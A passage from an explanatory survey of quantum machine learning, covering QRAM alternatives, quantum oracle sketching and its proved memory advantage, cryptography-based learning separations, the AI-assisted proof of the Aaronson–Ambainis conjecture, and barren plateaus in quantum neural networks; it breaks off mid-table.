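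A passive QRAM would avoid this objection because a lookup, once started, would run to the end without further energy or control, much as light passes through a lens. Jaques and Rattew examined the existing proposals for one and found every one fell short in some respect. They concluded that a passive QRAM that uses few resources and works at any size is unlikely with existing designs, though they did not prove it impossible. They also think smaller, error-corrected QRAMs will be useful in many quantum algorithms.

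Their argument is weaker if the quantum algorithm calculates its matrix from a formula, as in chemistry or topological data analysis, because no large memory has to be built. It is strongest for machine learning on stored data.

### Ways to avoid a perfect QRAM

Algorithms that make few lookups can work with a less reliable QRAM. In 2015 Srinivasan Arunachalam and colleagues showed that quantum search needs error rates so low that a bucket-brigade QRAM would require full error correction. An algorithm whose number of lookups grows only as a power of log N might not need full correction. This favours methods such as HHL, which also have the largest speedups.

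In 2025 Alexander Dalzell and colleagues designed a way to use a noisy QRAM in an error-corrected computer. The computer uses the noisy device to prepare many imperfect copies of a special state, combines them into a better one, and uses that for a reliable lookup. Only a small processor needs error correction, and its size grows as a power of log N. But each lookup requires rewriting the whole data set in the classical memory several times, so the classical work per lookup grows with N. This brings back much of Jaques and Rattew's objection.

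*Toward speedup without quantum coherent access* (Nghiem, 2026) replaces the QRAM with a quantum circuit that block-encodes the matrix. A classical computer builds this circuit by processing the matrix's known entries once. In general, the number of extra qubits grows with the number of nonzero entries, so a matrix with a trillion nonzero entries needs on the order of a trillion qubits. The running time for linear equations also grows with the Frobenius norm. For a sparse, well-conditioned matrix, this norm grows with the square root of the number of rows, so the exponential speedup disappears in the case where no classical match exists. The method needs far fewer qubits if the matrix has a special structure, such as a sum of a few products of small, known pieces.

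Another option is to shrink the data first. In *Small quantum computers and large classical data sets*, from 2020, Aram Harrow proposed that a classical computer replace a large data set with a coreset, a small set of weighted data points on which every candidate model has nearly the same error as on the full data. For example, a few thousand weighted points might represent a billion customers well enough to compare ways of grouping them. The quantum computer loads only the coreset and searches through the possible models.

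Harrow's approach works for clustering, logistic regression (a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes) and several other tasks. It needs no large QRAM, but the speedup comes from searching the models faster, so it is usually quadratic instead of exponential. Quantum oracle sketching, a more recent method, also avoids QRAM by building the lookup operation from a stream of data samples.

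## Can a quantum computer learn from classical data with far less memory?

Quantum oracle sketching lets a quantum computer query a data set without storing it in the computer or in a QRAM. In April 2026, Haimeng Zhao and six colleagues used it to prove that a small quantum computer can classify data with exponentially less memory than any classical machine. The proof holds even if BPP equals BQP. But the method saves memory, not running time, and AI training is mostly short of a different kind of memory.

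The team comes from Google Quantum AI and Caltech, and Zhao was a student researcher at Google for part of the work. Google builds quantum computers, so it has a commercial interest in finding uses for them.

### What the theorem compares

The data arrive as a stream of random samples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. The machine reads each sample, updates its memory and discards the sample. At the end, it has to give a new review the same label as a least-squares support vector machine trained on all the data. That method gives each of D features (here, words) a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum is close to +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The sign of a new review's sum is its predicted label.

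Zhao and colleagues proved that a quantum computer can do this with memory that grows only as a power of log D. A classical machine with memory of D^0.99 or less fails when given the same number of samples. For a billion features, log D is about 30 and D^0.99 is about 800 million. They proved similar results for solving linear equations and for dimension reduction, which here means finding the first principal component.

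The quantum algorithm is efficient only when each row and column of the data has few nonzero entries and the new item's weighted sum is not close to zero. The further the data is from meeting these conditions, the more samples the algorithm needs.

### How samples add up to a query

HHL and QSVT access their data through queries. Suppose f(x) is 1 if review x is positive and 0 if it is negative. A common query flips the sign of the amplitude of every x for which f(x) = 1. If four reviews have the values 0, 1, 1 and 0, the query turns the amplitudes (½, ½, ½, ½) into (½, −½, −½, ½). A QRAM can do this with one lookup in superposition.

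Oracle sketching performs the same flip gradually. Flipping an amplitude's sign is the same as rotating its phase by 180°. When the computer receives a sample x with f(x) = 1, it rotates the phase of x's amplitude by a small angle and leaves the others alone. If there are N reviews and the computer uses M samples for the query, the angle is 180° × N/M. Each review comes up M/N times on average, so the rotations for a review with f(x) = 1 add up to about 180°.

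With a million reviews and 100 million samples, each review comes up about 100 times, and each rotation is 1.8°. The number of appearances typically varies by about 10, so the total rotation misses 180° by about 18°. Overshooting and undershooting are about equally likely, so they largely cancel in the average over possible streams, which determines the measured probabilities. The remaining error is proportional to the square of the typical miss, and therefore to N/M.

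Random rotations usually introduce more error, with a general bound of N²/M. Under that bound, the same accuracy would require 100 trillion samples, which would remove any advantage. Zhao and colleagues get a bound of N/M because each rotation affects a single amplitude, so errors on different entries don't compound.

An algorithm that makes Q queries with a total error of ε can allow each query an error of only ε/Q. Each query then takes about NQ/ε fresh samples, and the whole algorithm takes about NQ²/ε. For N = 10⁶, Q = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁸ samples per query and 10⁹ in total, so the computer sees each of the million entries about a thousand times. These figures leave out a constant factor, for which *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (Gülbahar, 2026) gives a sufficient value of 2π², or about 20. Including it raises the total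 to about 2 × 10¹⁰ samples.

Zhao and colleagues proved that no other method can improve on the Q² growth. They also extended the technique from lists of zeros and ones to general vectors and sparse matrices, including the block encodings that QSVT needs. If the stream repeats each sample R times, the computer needs R times as many samples.

### Reading out a classifier

To train the classifier, the quantum computer sketches the data table and the labels, then uses QSVT to solve the least-squares problem, which produces a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the D weights. Reading out every weight would take far too long, but labelling a review requires only the sign of the inner product of the weights and the review's features.

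A standard circuit called the Hadamard test measures this with one extra qubit. If c is the inner product of the two vectors after scaling both to length 1, the qubit returns 0 with probability (1 + c)/2. The result is 0 in 60% of runs if c is 0.2, and in 40% if c is −0.2. Finding the sign of c takes about 1/c² runs. Every run destroys the state, so the computer must start again with fresh samples for each new review.

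Classical shadows avoid this repetition. The quantum computer prepares many copies of the state, applies a randomly chosen operation to each, measures it, and stores the operation and the result in ordinary memory. A classical computer can later use these records to estimate many properties of the state. Ordinary shadows can't distinguish a state from the same state with every sign reversed. This is a problem because reversing the signs of the weights would swap all the labels. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined shadows with the Hadamard test, in a method they call interferometric classical shadows.

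The stored records are a complete classical model whose size grows only as a power of log D. The model can label any number of new items without a quantum computer, provided each item has few nonzero features and a weighted sum that isn't too close to zero. Holevo's bound still holds, because nobody can recover all D weights from the records.

### Why a small classical machine fails

The lower bound for classical machines comes from a problem in which the machine must work out some property of a hidden list of N zeros and ones from a stream of noisy samples. In the hard cases, each useful piece of information is spread over a block of N samples, so the machine must carry what it learned from one block into the next.

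A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from block to block. A stream of M samples has M/N blocks, so the machine can extract at most about S·M/N useful bits. It needs at least as many as the classical query complexity of the property, Q_C. Apart from constants, this gives

M × S ≥ N × Q_C.

The quantum computer uses about N·Q² samples at a fixed error. A classical machine limited to the same number of samples therefore needs a memory of at least Q_C/Q². Searching an unsorted list of N items takes about Q = √N quantum queries or Q_C = N classical queries, so the ratio is about 1 and the bound gives no memory advantage. The bound gives an advantage only when the quantum computer's advantage in queries is more than quadratic.

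Zhao and colleagues used Forrelation, a problem based on comparing one vector with the Fourier transform of another. In its strongest form, a quantum computer needs a fixed number of queries to a list of N entries, while a classical one needs nearly N. Suppose the list has 10¹² entries, and the problem takes 10 quantum queries or 10¹¹ classical ones. The quantum computer then uses about 10¹⁴ samples, and 40 of its qubits can hold an index into the list. A classical machine with the same samples needs at least a billion bits of memory.

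The proof extends this bound to classification by using data sets whose classifier encodes the quantum circuit that solves the hidden-list problem. The clock construction does much the same for linear equations.

The argument depends only on how many bits a machine can carry forward, so unlimited computing time doesn't help, and the result needs no unproved assumption about which problems are hard. It does assume that quantum mechanics remains correct for large quantum computers. The memory gap is about as large as possible, because a classical machine with a memory of roughly N can store all the data and simulate the small quantum computer.

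### Data that keep changing

A classical machine can make up for a smaller memory by reading more samples. In the last example, the inequality doesn't rule out a machine with a million bits that reads 10¹⁷ samples instead of 10¹⁴. So for a fixed data source, this argument proves only a polynomial gap in samples.

The gap becomes superpolynomial, meaning larger than any fixed power, if the source keeps changing. A small classical machine can't collect enough information before the pattern changes, so in each period it does only slightly better than guessing. The proof uses a version of the XOR lemma, a result about combining many hard questions into one. Suppose a machine answers each of ten independent yes-or-no questions correctly 55% of the time. Its chance of correctly saying whether the number of yeses is odd is then only 5 × 10⁻¹¹ above one half. An edge that small is useless without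 an enormous number of samples. The quantum computer can answer each question reliably before the pattern changes.

For fixed sources, Zhao and colleagues also expect a superpolynomial gap in running time when the classical memory is very small. This expectation, unlike the memory result, depends on unproved assumptions about classical algorithms.

### Simulations on reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory needed for two main data sets, IMDb film reviews and the gene activity of 68,000 human blood cells. The tasks were to sort items into two categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and to find the data's first principal component. They also used posts from 20 internet newsgroups and a set of chemical compounds tested for binding to thrombin, a blood-clotting protein.

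Memory here means the largest number of units in use at any time, where a unit is one logical qubit for the quantum computer or one stored number for a classical machine. The sample being read doesn't count.

| Method | What counts as memory |
|---|---|
| Oracle sketching | Working qubits, plus one ordinary number for a running average |
| Classical sparse-matrix methods and quantum methods with QRAM | Every nonzero entry in the data |
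| Streaming with feature hashing | One weight for each group of merged features |
| Adaptive streaming | Every stored weight, feature index and counter |

Feature hashing saves memory by assigning features to groups at random, so two unrelated words may share a weight. Adaptive streaming keeps exact weights for the features that seem most important.

The number of qubits depends on the table's dimensions and the maximum number of nonzero entries in any row or column. For example, a table of 50,000 reviews and 100,000 words, with at most 30,000 nonzero entries in any row or column, would need 36 qubits for row and column positions, 15 to number the nonzero entries and 3 for other steps, for a total of 54. All the real data sets needed fewer than 60.

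The reported memory saving at the same accuracy was four to six orders of magnitude. According to Gülbahar's summary, it was six compared with methods that store the whole data set and four compared with streaming methods. The adaptive methods beat feature hashing by up to 7 percentage points at medium memory sizes, but by no more than 0.2 points at the largest. On the reviews, blood cells and newsgroups, every streaming method needed more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum result. That minimum is about 170 times the number of qubits, or about 10,000 times if each number is counted as 64 bits.

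In absolute terms, the memory saved is small. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up about half a gigabyte and fit on a phone. The case for a quantum computer depends on the saving continuing to grow as data sets get much larger.

Nobody ran the full quantum algorithm, even in simulation, because circuits on about 60 qubits are too large for classical computers to simulate. Zhao and colleagues instead solved the classification problems exactly on a classical computer and reported the result as the quantum algorithm's, since that algorithm provably converges to the same answer given enough samples. They did simulate the sketching step, for lists of 100 to 1,000 entries and small matrices, and the errors closely matched the predicted formulas.

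They assumed that samples and time were plentiful, and did not estimate how many samples the real data sets would require. They acknowledge that their proved bounds give impractical numbers. If the inner product that decides a label is about 10⁻⁴, the simple readout takes on the order of 10⁸ repetitions, each with fresh samples. They expect the actual number to be lower, because a label can be right even when the inner product is estimated roughly, but checking this would require simulating the whole circuit.

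### How far does the advantage extend?

A classical machine that can store the data takes a similar amount of time to the quantum one, and Zhao and colleagues grant that it may be faster in practice because classical gates are faster. An ordinary laptop can store the film reviews. Streaming the reviews repeatedly also requires storing them somewhere, and neither machine's memory total includes that storage.

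The proofs of the lower bounds use specially constructed data. Zhao and colleagues reply that they didn't design their algorithm for those cases and that it works on any data that meet its conditions. They add that a classical algorithm that works on all such data must also handle the hard cases. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but a company only needs a method that works on its own data, and a classical method with little memory might do well on that.

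Sadeghi (2026), in *Quantum Advantage on Classical Data*, accepts the proof but stresses that the classical competitors were general-purpose algorithms. In practice, machine learning methods compete against others tuned to the task. The two adaptive methods partly address this, since they choose which features to keep as they learn, but Zhao and colleagues leave methods designed for a particular data set to future work. Sadeghi also places the result between the first and second stages of a five-stage scale for quantum applications, which Babbush and McClean, two of Zhao's co-authors, helped to develop. The second stage is finding concrete hard instances, and the third is connecting them to a real application.

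The most quoted claim about the work comes from Zhao's Quantum Frontiers post, *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, which says that a quantum computer with 300 logical qubits could beat a classical one that used every atom in the observable universe. Zhao adds that this would take data sets and processing times on the scale of the universe. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the data set would need at least about 10⁸⁰ samples. Reading them at a trillion per second would take 10⁶⁸ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

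### Later work

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) was the first detailed outside study of the practical requirements. Markidis simulated a search for related DNA sequences among 32 artificial ones, which together contained 16,288 overlapping four-letter fragments. With 8,192 random samples, about half the number of fragments, the method found a sequence from the right family 99% of the time. So a task that needs only a rough similarity score may need far fewer samples than the theory suggests.

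The circuits needed too many gates for current machines. In a smaller test with nine qubits, 1,024 samples compiled into about a million two-qubit gates, roughly a thousand per sample. Merging repeated samples reduced this to 398,000 at best, which is still too many. Merging also requires a classical computer to process the samples and store the finished circuit in advance, and the proved memory advantage doesn't carry over to that arrangement. To keep the advantage, the quantum computer must preserve its state while incoming data control the computation. Markidis concludes that current platforms can't practically do this.

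The two closest experiments used trapped ions, and neither used oracle sketching. One group ran a related streaming algorithm, and another demonstrated an unconditional memory advantage on a different communication task.

Voronova (2026), in *Four Ways to Stream*, points out that many earlier quantum memory advantages depend on the data arriving in an awkward order. Suppose a stream contains a million labelled points, followed by questions about whether particular pairs of points have the same label. A classical machine has to remember about a thousand labels to have a good chance of answering one of the questions. If labels and questions are mixed at random, a question arrives early, and the machine can wait for the two labels it needs. Zhao and colleagues use random samples, so their result doesn't need an adversary to choose the order, but their hard cases still spread the useful information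 over long blocks.

Voronova also proved a limit on reusing quantum memory. For one standard task of this kind, answering m questions from a single stored quantum state takes a number of qubits proportional to m, at least until m approaches the square root of the data size. Each measurement uses up part of what was stored. A small memory is enough if data keep arriving between questions, because the computer can then rebuild the state.

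Gülbahar applied oracle sketching to networks of cheap sensors that transmit their readings and then erase them. The receiver gets a map of which sensors are neighbours only afterwards, and must then judge how often neighbours disagree. For N sensors, the quantum memory needed grows with log N, while the classical memory grows at least as fast as √N. A classical method that stores readings from a random subset of the sensors needs about √N·log N bits, which is only about 5 megabytes for a trillion sensors. If the map arrives before the readings, a classical receiver can pick a few pairs of neighbours in advance, and the exponential advantage disappears.

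### Is AI training short of this kind of memory?

Oracle sketching reduces the working memory needed by a machine that processes data once and can't store them. Developers of large language models can store their training data, since 10¹³ tokens at four bytes each take about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Training also already processes data as a stream, with the computer loading a batch of text, updating the weights and moving on to the next batch.

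The scarce resource is the fast memory on AI chips, which has to hold the model's weights and the intermediate results of each training step. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up a terabyte. The quantum classifier can save memory by never writing out its weights because a linear classifier needs only the sign of one inner product. A language model passes its data through many nonlinear layers, and Zhao and colleagues do not show how to train such a model without writing out its weights. Sadeghi notes that the result does not cover the memory costs of deep learning, and Zhao agrees in a post that it doesn't imply any immediate use for large language models.

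Iordanis Kerenidis, who co-wrote the quantum recommendation algorithm and now also works at the company Quantum Signals, takes a similar view. In *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), he accepts that the advantage is unconditional but classes it under the quantum version of traditional, kernel-based machine learning, which he treats separately from deep learning. Zhao compares quantum AI today with the years before deep learning, when support vector machines were a leading method. Sadeghi calls this an interesting analogy but not evidence.

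The method is better suited to data that arrives too fast to store. Quantum Frontiers gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, which produces petabytes of data an hour and may keep only one collision event in 100,000. A quantum computer could in principle learn from every event as it happens, but it would have to process data as fast as the detectors produce it, and even one petabyte an hour is about 280 billion bytes a second.

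## What structure must classical data have for a proved quantum advantage?

The memory advantage of oracle sketching needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't make learning faster. To prove that a quantum computer can learn faster from classical data, researchers plant a pattern in the data that a quantum computer can find quickly but no known classical algorithm can. Most of these patterns come from cryptography. In November 2026, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture showed that large quantum advantages on yes-or-no questions always require special structure in the input.

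### A pattern hidden in logarithms

The best-known example is in *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning* (Liu, Arunachalam and Temme, 2020). The data points are the numbers from 1 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. Arithmetic is modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Every data point is a power of a suitable number g, and the exponent is the point's discrete logarithm. A point is labelled positive if its logarithm lies in one half of the possible range and negative otherwise. The learner has to work out from labelled examples where the positive half starts.

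If p = 11 and g = 2, the discrete logarithm of 5 is 4, because 2⁴ = 16 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. Suppose the positive half covers the logarithms 1 to 5.

| Discrete logarithm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Label | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |

The labels look random when the numbers are listed from 1 to 10 (−, +, −, +, +, −, −, +, −, +), but sorting the numbers by their logarithms puts all the + labels in one half and all the − labels in the other.

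A quantum computer can calculate discrete logarithms in polynomial time with Shor's algorithm. Assuming that no classical algorithm can do this, Liu and colleagues proved that no efficient classical learner can label new points noticeably better than guessing. Their quantum classifier runs in polynomial time and labels at least 99% of new points correctly, with probability at least two thirds over the choice of examples and the measurement noise. They call this an exponential speedup, although the assumption guarantees only that the classical time grows faster than any polynomial.

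The training examples don't help a classical learner because it could make them itself. It can choose the power 6, calculate 2⁶ = 64, and divide by 11 to get the remainder 9. It then knows that 9 has the logarithm 6 and a negative label, without having to calculate a logarithm. So a classical algorithm that could learn from such examples to label new points could also label them without being given any data. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s that telling which half a logarithm lies in, even for slightly more than half of all numbers, is as hard as calculating logarithms exactly. A classical computer can also use this method to make labelled test points and check a quantum learner's answers.

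The quantum classifier is a support vector machine that uses a quantum computer only to measure how similar two points are. For each number x, the quantum computer prepares an equal superposition of x, xg, xg² and so on. With four terms in the example above, the state for 2 contains 2, 4, 8 and 5, and the state for 4 contains 4, 8, 5 and 10. They share three of their four numbers, so their similarity is (3/4)², or 9/16. The state for 9 contains 9, 7, 3 and 6, none of which are in the state for 2, so the similarity between 9 and 2 is zero. Numbers with nearby logarithms therefore count as similar, and an ordinary computer can then find the boundary.

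Support vector machines are a general-purpose method, but whoever designs this similarity measure must know p and g and already suspect that logarithms matter. *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* (2026), a review, reports that the advantage also holds for a similarity measure that is based on small groups of qubits and is easier to measure in an experiment. Neither result implies an advantage on ordinary data such as images.

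### What counts as a learning advantage?

*Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* (Gyurik and Dunjko, 2023) examines when such a result is really about learning. In its framework, an efficient learner sees random labelled examples, runs in polynomial time, and outputs a rule that labels most new points correctly. The rule must also be quick to apply, because otherwise the learner could leave all the hard computation until then. A problem separates quantum from classical learning if an efficient quantum learner can solve it but no efficient classical learner can, even with the training data.

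Training data matter because a function can be hard to calculate but easy to predict from examples. Suppose a quantum circuit has one gate with an adjustable angle x, and its average output is a + b·cos x + c·sin x. A classical computer may be unable to calculate a, b and c from the circuit's design. But if examples show outputs of 0.9 at 0°, 0.6 at 90° and 0.1 at 180°, then a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1. The classical computer can then predict an output of 0.4 at 270° without simulating the circuit. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (2020) argued that data can let classical models match quantum ones in this way.

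Gyurik and Dunjko's general proof therefore requires a stronger assumption than BQP being larger than BPP. It needs a function that stays hard on typical inputs even for a classical computer that receives a helpful string of polynomial length in advance. They also showed that every BQP-complete problem, including inverting sparse matrices, gives a learning advantage on some distribution of inputs, unless discrete logarithms are easy for classical computers. But that distribution is artificial, because it encodes discrete logarithms in the inputs.

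Some separations involve no learning. If we already knew that the positive half covered the logarithms 1 to 5, a quantum computer could label every point without seeing an example, but a classical computer still couldn't. Gyurik and Dunjko therefore distinguish identifying the right rule from evaluating it. In the discrete-logarithm problem, most of the difficulty is in evaluation, so the user needs a quantum computer to label each new point.

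An older problem based on cube roots needs the quantum computer only for training. Let N be the product of two secret primes. The cube root of x modulo N is the number whose cube leaves the remainder x when divided by N, so for N = 33 the cube root of 8 is 2. Researchers believe cube roots are hard to find for large N, an assumption closely tied to RSA encryption. But anyone who can factor N can find a power that undoes cubing. For N = 33 it is the seventh power, so 8⁷ = 2,097,152 leaves a remainder of 2. Once a quantum computer has found this power, an ordinary computer can calculate any cube root. In the learning problem, the label is one particular bit of the cube root, and the learner needs the examples only to find out which bit.

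Gyurik and Dunjko went further with a problem in which the label of x is xᵈ modulo N, where d is secret. Anyone who knows d and N can calculate the labels on an ordinary computer, so the only hard part is finding d from the examples. *Relation between quantum advantage in supervised learning and quantum computational advantage* (2023) gives other learning tasks based on factoring. Gyurik and Dunjko noted that the proved advantages on classical data had all come from artificial data sets inspired by cryptography.

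### Waves in bell-shaped data

*Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (Lewis, Gilboa and McClean, 2025) studies a problem closer to ordinary machine learning. The learner has to reproduce a periodic neuron whose weights are unknown. The neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a cosine, or a mixture of a few cosines, to the result. Some real neural networks are built from neurons of this type.

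Gradient descent does badly on this problem. With one input x and a weight of 50, the output cos(2π·50x) goes through 50 cycles between x = 0 and x = 1. If the inputs are spread evenly over that range, guessing a weight of 49 produces the same average error as guessing 20, so the error is almost useless for deciding which way to adjust the guess. For Gaussian inputs, Lewis and colleagues proved that the number of gradient samples needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables or the sum of the squared weights, whichever is smaller.

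The quantum algorithm uses a Fourier transform to find the wave's period along each input in turn, which gives the weights. Ordinary gradient descent then fits the mixture of cosines. The number of quantum queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The result is a list of numbers that any computer can use.

Earlier proofs of this kind mostly required uniformly distributed inputs. Lewis and colleagues' proof also covers Gaussian, generalised Gaussian and logistic distributions, which appear in areas such as image processing and the study of population growth. But the distributions have to be wide enough that, for a Gaussian, the density along any one input falls by no more than about 10% over the range used. With 100 inputs these drops multiply, so the density in a corner can still be nearly 40,000 times lower than at the centre.

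The bigger weakness is that the classical learner gets gradients, while the quantum one gets a superposition of all possible inputs with their labels. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that loading this state from stored examples would probably take a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which would cancel the advantage. They suggest applying the method to a function that is already known but too complicated to understand, such as a trained neural network. A quantum computer could run the network on a superposition of inputs and look for a simpler description of it. Some evidence suggests that large language models contain periodic features, but it's unclear whether they have enough of this structure for the method to help.

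The proof also doesn't cover many classical methods. It rules out gradient methods and, for Gaussian inputs, a wider class that includes dimension reduction and methods based on averages. Other researchers have shown that no efficient classical algorithm can learn periodic neurons from slightly noisy data if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Lewis and colleagues expect the same to hold in their setting but have not proved it.

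### How safe are the assumptions?

| Learning problem | What must be hard for classical computers | Quantum computer needed after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Which half contains the discrete logarithm | Discrete logarithms for a fixed prime of each length | Yes |
| One bit of a cube root | Cube roots for a fixed N of each length | No |
| Secret power d | Cube roots for N of a restricted type | No |
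| Periodic neuron | No assumption, but the proof covers only some classical methods | No |

Cryptographers usually assume that no efficient algorithm finds discrete logarithms for most primes. Gyurik and Dunjko found that the argument of Liu and colleagues needs a stronger assumption, because a classical learner could be designed around one particular prime. The standard assumption is enough for a modified problem in which some labels encode the prime and the number g. They call the assumption behind the secret-power problem plausible but relatively unexplored.

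A quantum speedup is more secure when it has a hardness proof than when it rests only on the lack of a known classical algorithm. The speedup for optimised random features had no such proof, and Isogai and colleagues removed that speedup in 2026. But a fast classical algorithm for discrete logarithms would also eliminate the advantage Liu and colleagues proved. If classical attacks improved by less, the theorem would still hold, but the primes would need to be larger.

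The April 2026 review of quantum kernels still describes discrete logarithms as widely believed to be beyond efficient classical algorithms. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, November 2026) states that the lattice problems used in newer encryption still appear to resist both quantum and classical algorithms. Both claims are judgements based on published attacks, not proofs.

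### Why yes-or-no questions need rare inputs

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had long suspected that a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about random input with superpolynomially fewer queries than a classical computer. On 6 November 2026, Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved their conjecture (*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). Swayne reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorem.

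*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. The paper proves that if the polynomial has degree d and variance v, at least one bit has an influence of (v/d)⁷ or more. The best earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially with the degree.

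Two examples show why the theorem needs both variance and low degree. The average of 10,000 bits has degree 1, and each bit has an influence of only 1 in 100 million, but the average hardly varies from one random input to the next. A polynomial that returns 1 if most of 10,001 bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, varies a great deal. Flipping any one bit changes the polynomial's value in only 0.8% of cases, but the polynomial has degree 10,001.

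The link to quantum computing is a result from 1998. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. A classical algorithm can estimate that probability as follows:

1. It finds the most influential bit in the polynomial.
2. It looks up that bit and puts its value into the polynomial.
3. It repeats these steps until the polynomial is almost constant. That constant is approximately the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes.

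The bits' influences add up to at most 2T at the start, and each lookup reduces the total by a noticeable amount on average. The process therefore ends after a number of lookups polynomial in T on most inputs.

The proved bound for T quantum queries is (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) classical queries, where ε is the allowed error in the probability and δ is the share of inputs on which the method may fail. For 10 quantum queries and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 7 × 10³⁴. Within days, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) used part of Turturean's argument to get a much better bound for problems that allow only some inputs. If a tenth of all inputs are allowed and the classical algorithm may answer wrongly on a tenth of those, the new bound for 10 quantum queries is about 10¹⁰ classical queries, ignoring constant factors.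 A large polynomial advantage is therefore still possible.

A superpolynomial saving on a yes-or-no question is possible only if the allowed inputs are very rare or the saving fails on most of them. Inputs with a hidden period are rare enough. For example, only one in 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits has a second half that repeats the first. Making zeros more common than ones does not add enough structure. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) showed that the conjecture for evenly balanced bits implies the same for bits that are, say, 90% zeros. Images, text and customer records are far from random in other ways, so the theorem doesn't rule out an advantage on them. It also gives no reason to expect one, because a quantum algorithm needs structure it can use.

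Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that the proof rules out only a type of speedup that he and Ambainis already believed didn't exist. He was replying to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote after the announcement that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The proof doesn't affect Shor's factoring algorithm, because that algorithm relies on a periodic function. Nor does it affect quantum simulations of physics and chemistry, since they generally don't work by querying an unknown input.

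The theorem also limits only the number of lookups, not the running time. Finding the most influential bit may take a classical computer a very long time, even if it needs to look up only a few bits. The theorem also doesn't apply to search problems, where the answer is a string instead of a yes or no. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem on random inputs that a quantum computer solves with exponentially fewer lookups than any classical one.

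## Do quantum neural networks beat classical ones?

Quantum neural networks have not beaten classical ones so far, at least on ordinary data such as images, text and medical records. A quantum neural network uses a circuit with adjustable gates. Most of the proofs in the last section assume data with a planted pattern, whereas the designers of these networks hope that training will find whatever patterns the data contain, as it does in classical neural networks. This has become one of the field's main approaches because it needs no QRAM and can run on today's small machines. But the circuits researchers have studied tend to be either very hard to train or easy to imitate on a classical computer.

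### How to train a quantum circuit

A variational quantum circuit, the usual form of quantum neural network, begins with gates that load the data. A common design rotates each qubit by an angle proportional to one number in the input. Training adjusts the angles of further gates, some of which act on pairs of qubits. Many designs alternate several layers of loading gates and trainable gates. A measurement at the end returns 1 or −1, and the average over many runs is the circuit's prediction.

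The smallest quantum neural network has one qubit, which starts in state 0. One gate rotates it by the input x and another by a trainable angle θ, so the average measurement result is cos(x + θ). If positive examples have x = 60° and negative ones have x = 240°, setting θ to −60° gives predictions of 1 and −1, respectively.

An ordinary computer chooses the angles. It calculates a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels, and changes each angle in the direction that reduces the loss. To find that direction, it needs the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each angle. For standard rotation gates, the average output has the form a + b·cos θ + c·sin θ when only one angle varies, so its slope is exactly half the difference between the outputs at θ + 90° and θ − 90°. If those outputs are 0.6 and 0.4, the slope is 0.1.

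This "parameter-shift rule" is simple but slow. For a single training step, a circuit with 1,000 trainable angles needs many runs at each of 2,000 settings for each training example. In a classical network, backpropagation computes all the slopes together in about the time of a few predictions.

A quantum kernel uses a quantum circuit only to compare data points. The quantum computer loads one point, then runs the loading circuit for a second point backwards. The share of runs that end with every qubit at 0 measures how similar the two points are. A thousand examples require about 500,000 comparisons, one for each pair. An ordinary support vector machine then learns to classify points from these similarities, with one trainable weight per example. The discrete-logarithm classifier works this way.

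A kernel model's weights are easy to train, but the similarities it computes between data points can become too small to use. Suppose each of 50 qubits holds one feature, and two points differ by 60° in every feature. Each qubit multiplies their similarity by 3/4, so the result is about 6 in 10 million. If all the points are this far apart, each looks similar only to itself, and the model can memorise the training examples but not predict new ones.

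### Barren plateaus

Variational circuits have a related problem. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that for many large circuits, the loss is almost perfectly flat nearly everywhere. This is a barren plateau. If the starting angles are random, the variance of each slope satisfies

Var(∂ℓ/∂θ) ≤ C·b⁻ⁿ,

where ℓ is the loss, n is the number of qubits, and C and b are constants with b greater than 1. The average slope is zero, so the square root of the variance gives its typical size.

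If C = 1 and b = 2, the variance at 50 qubits is 2⁻⁵⁰, and a typical slope is about 3 in 100 million. The average of M measurements that each return 1 or −1 has an error of about 1/√M, so reducing the error to the size of the slope takes 2⁵⁰ measurements, or about 10¹⁵. The table compares this with a circuit whose variance shrinks only as 1/n².

| Qubits | Measurements per slope, barren plateau | Time at a million measurements per second | Measurements if the variance is 1/n² |
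|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 100 |
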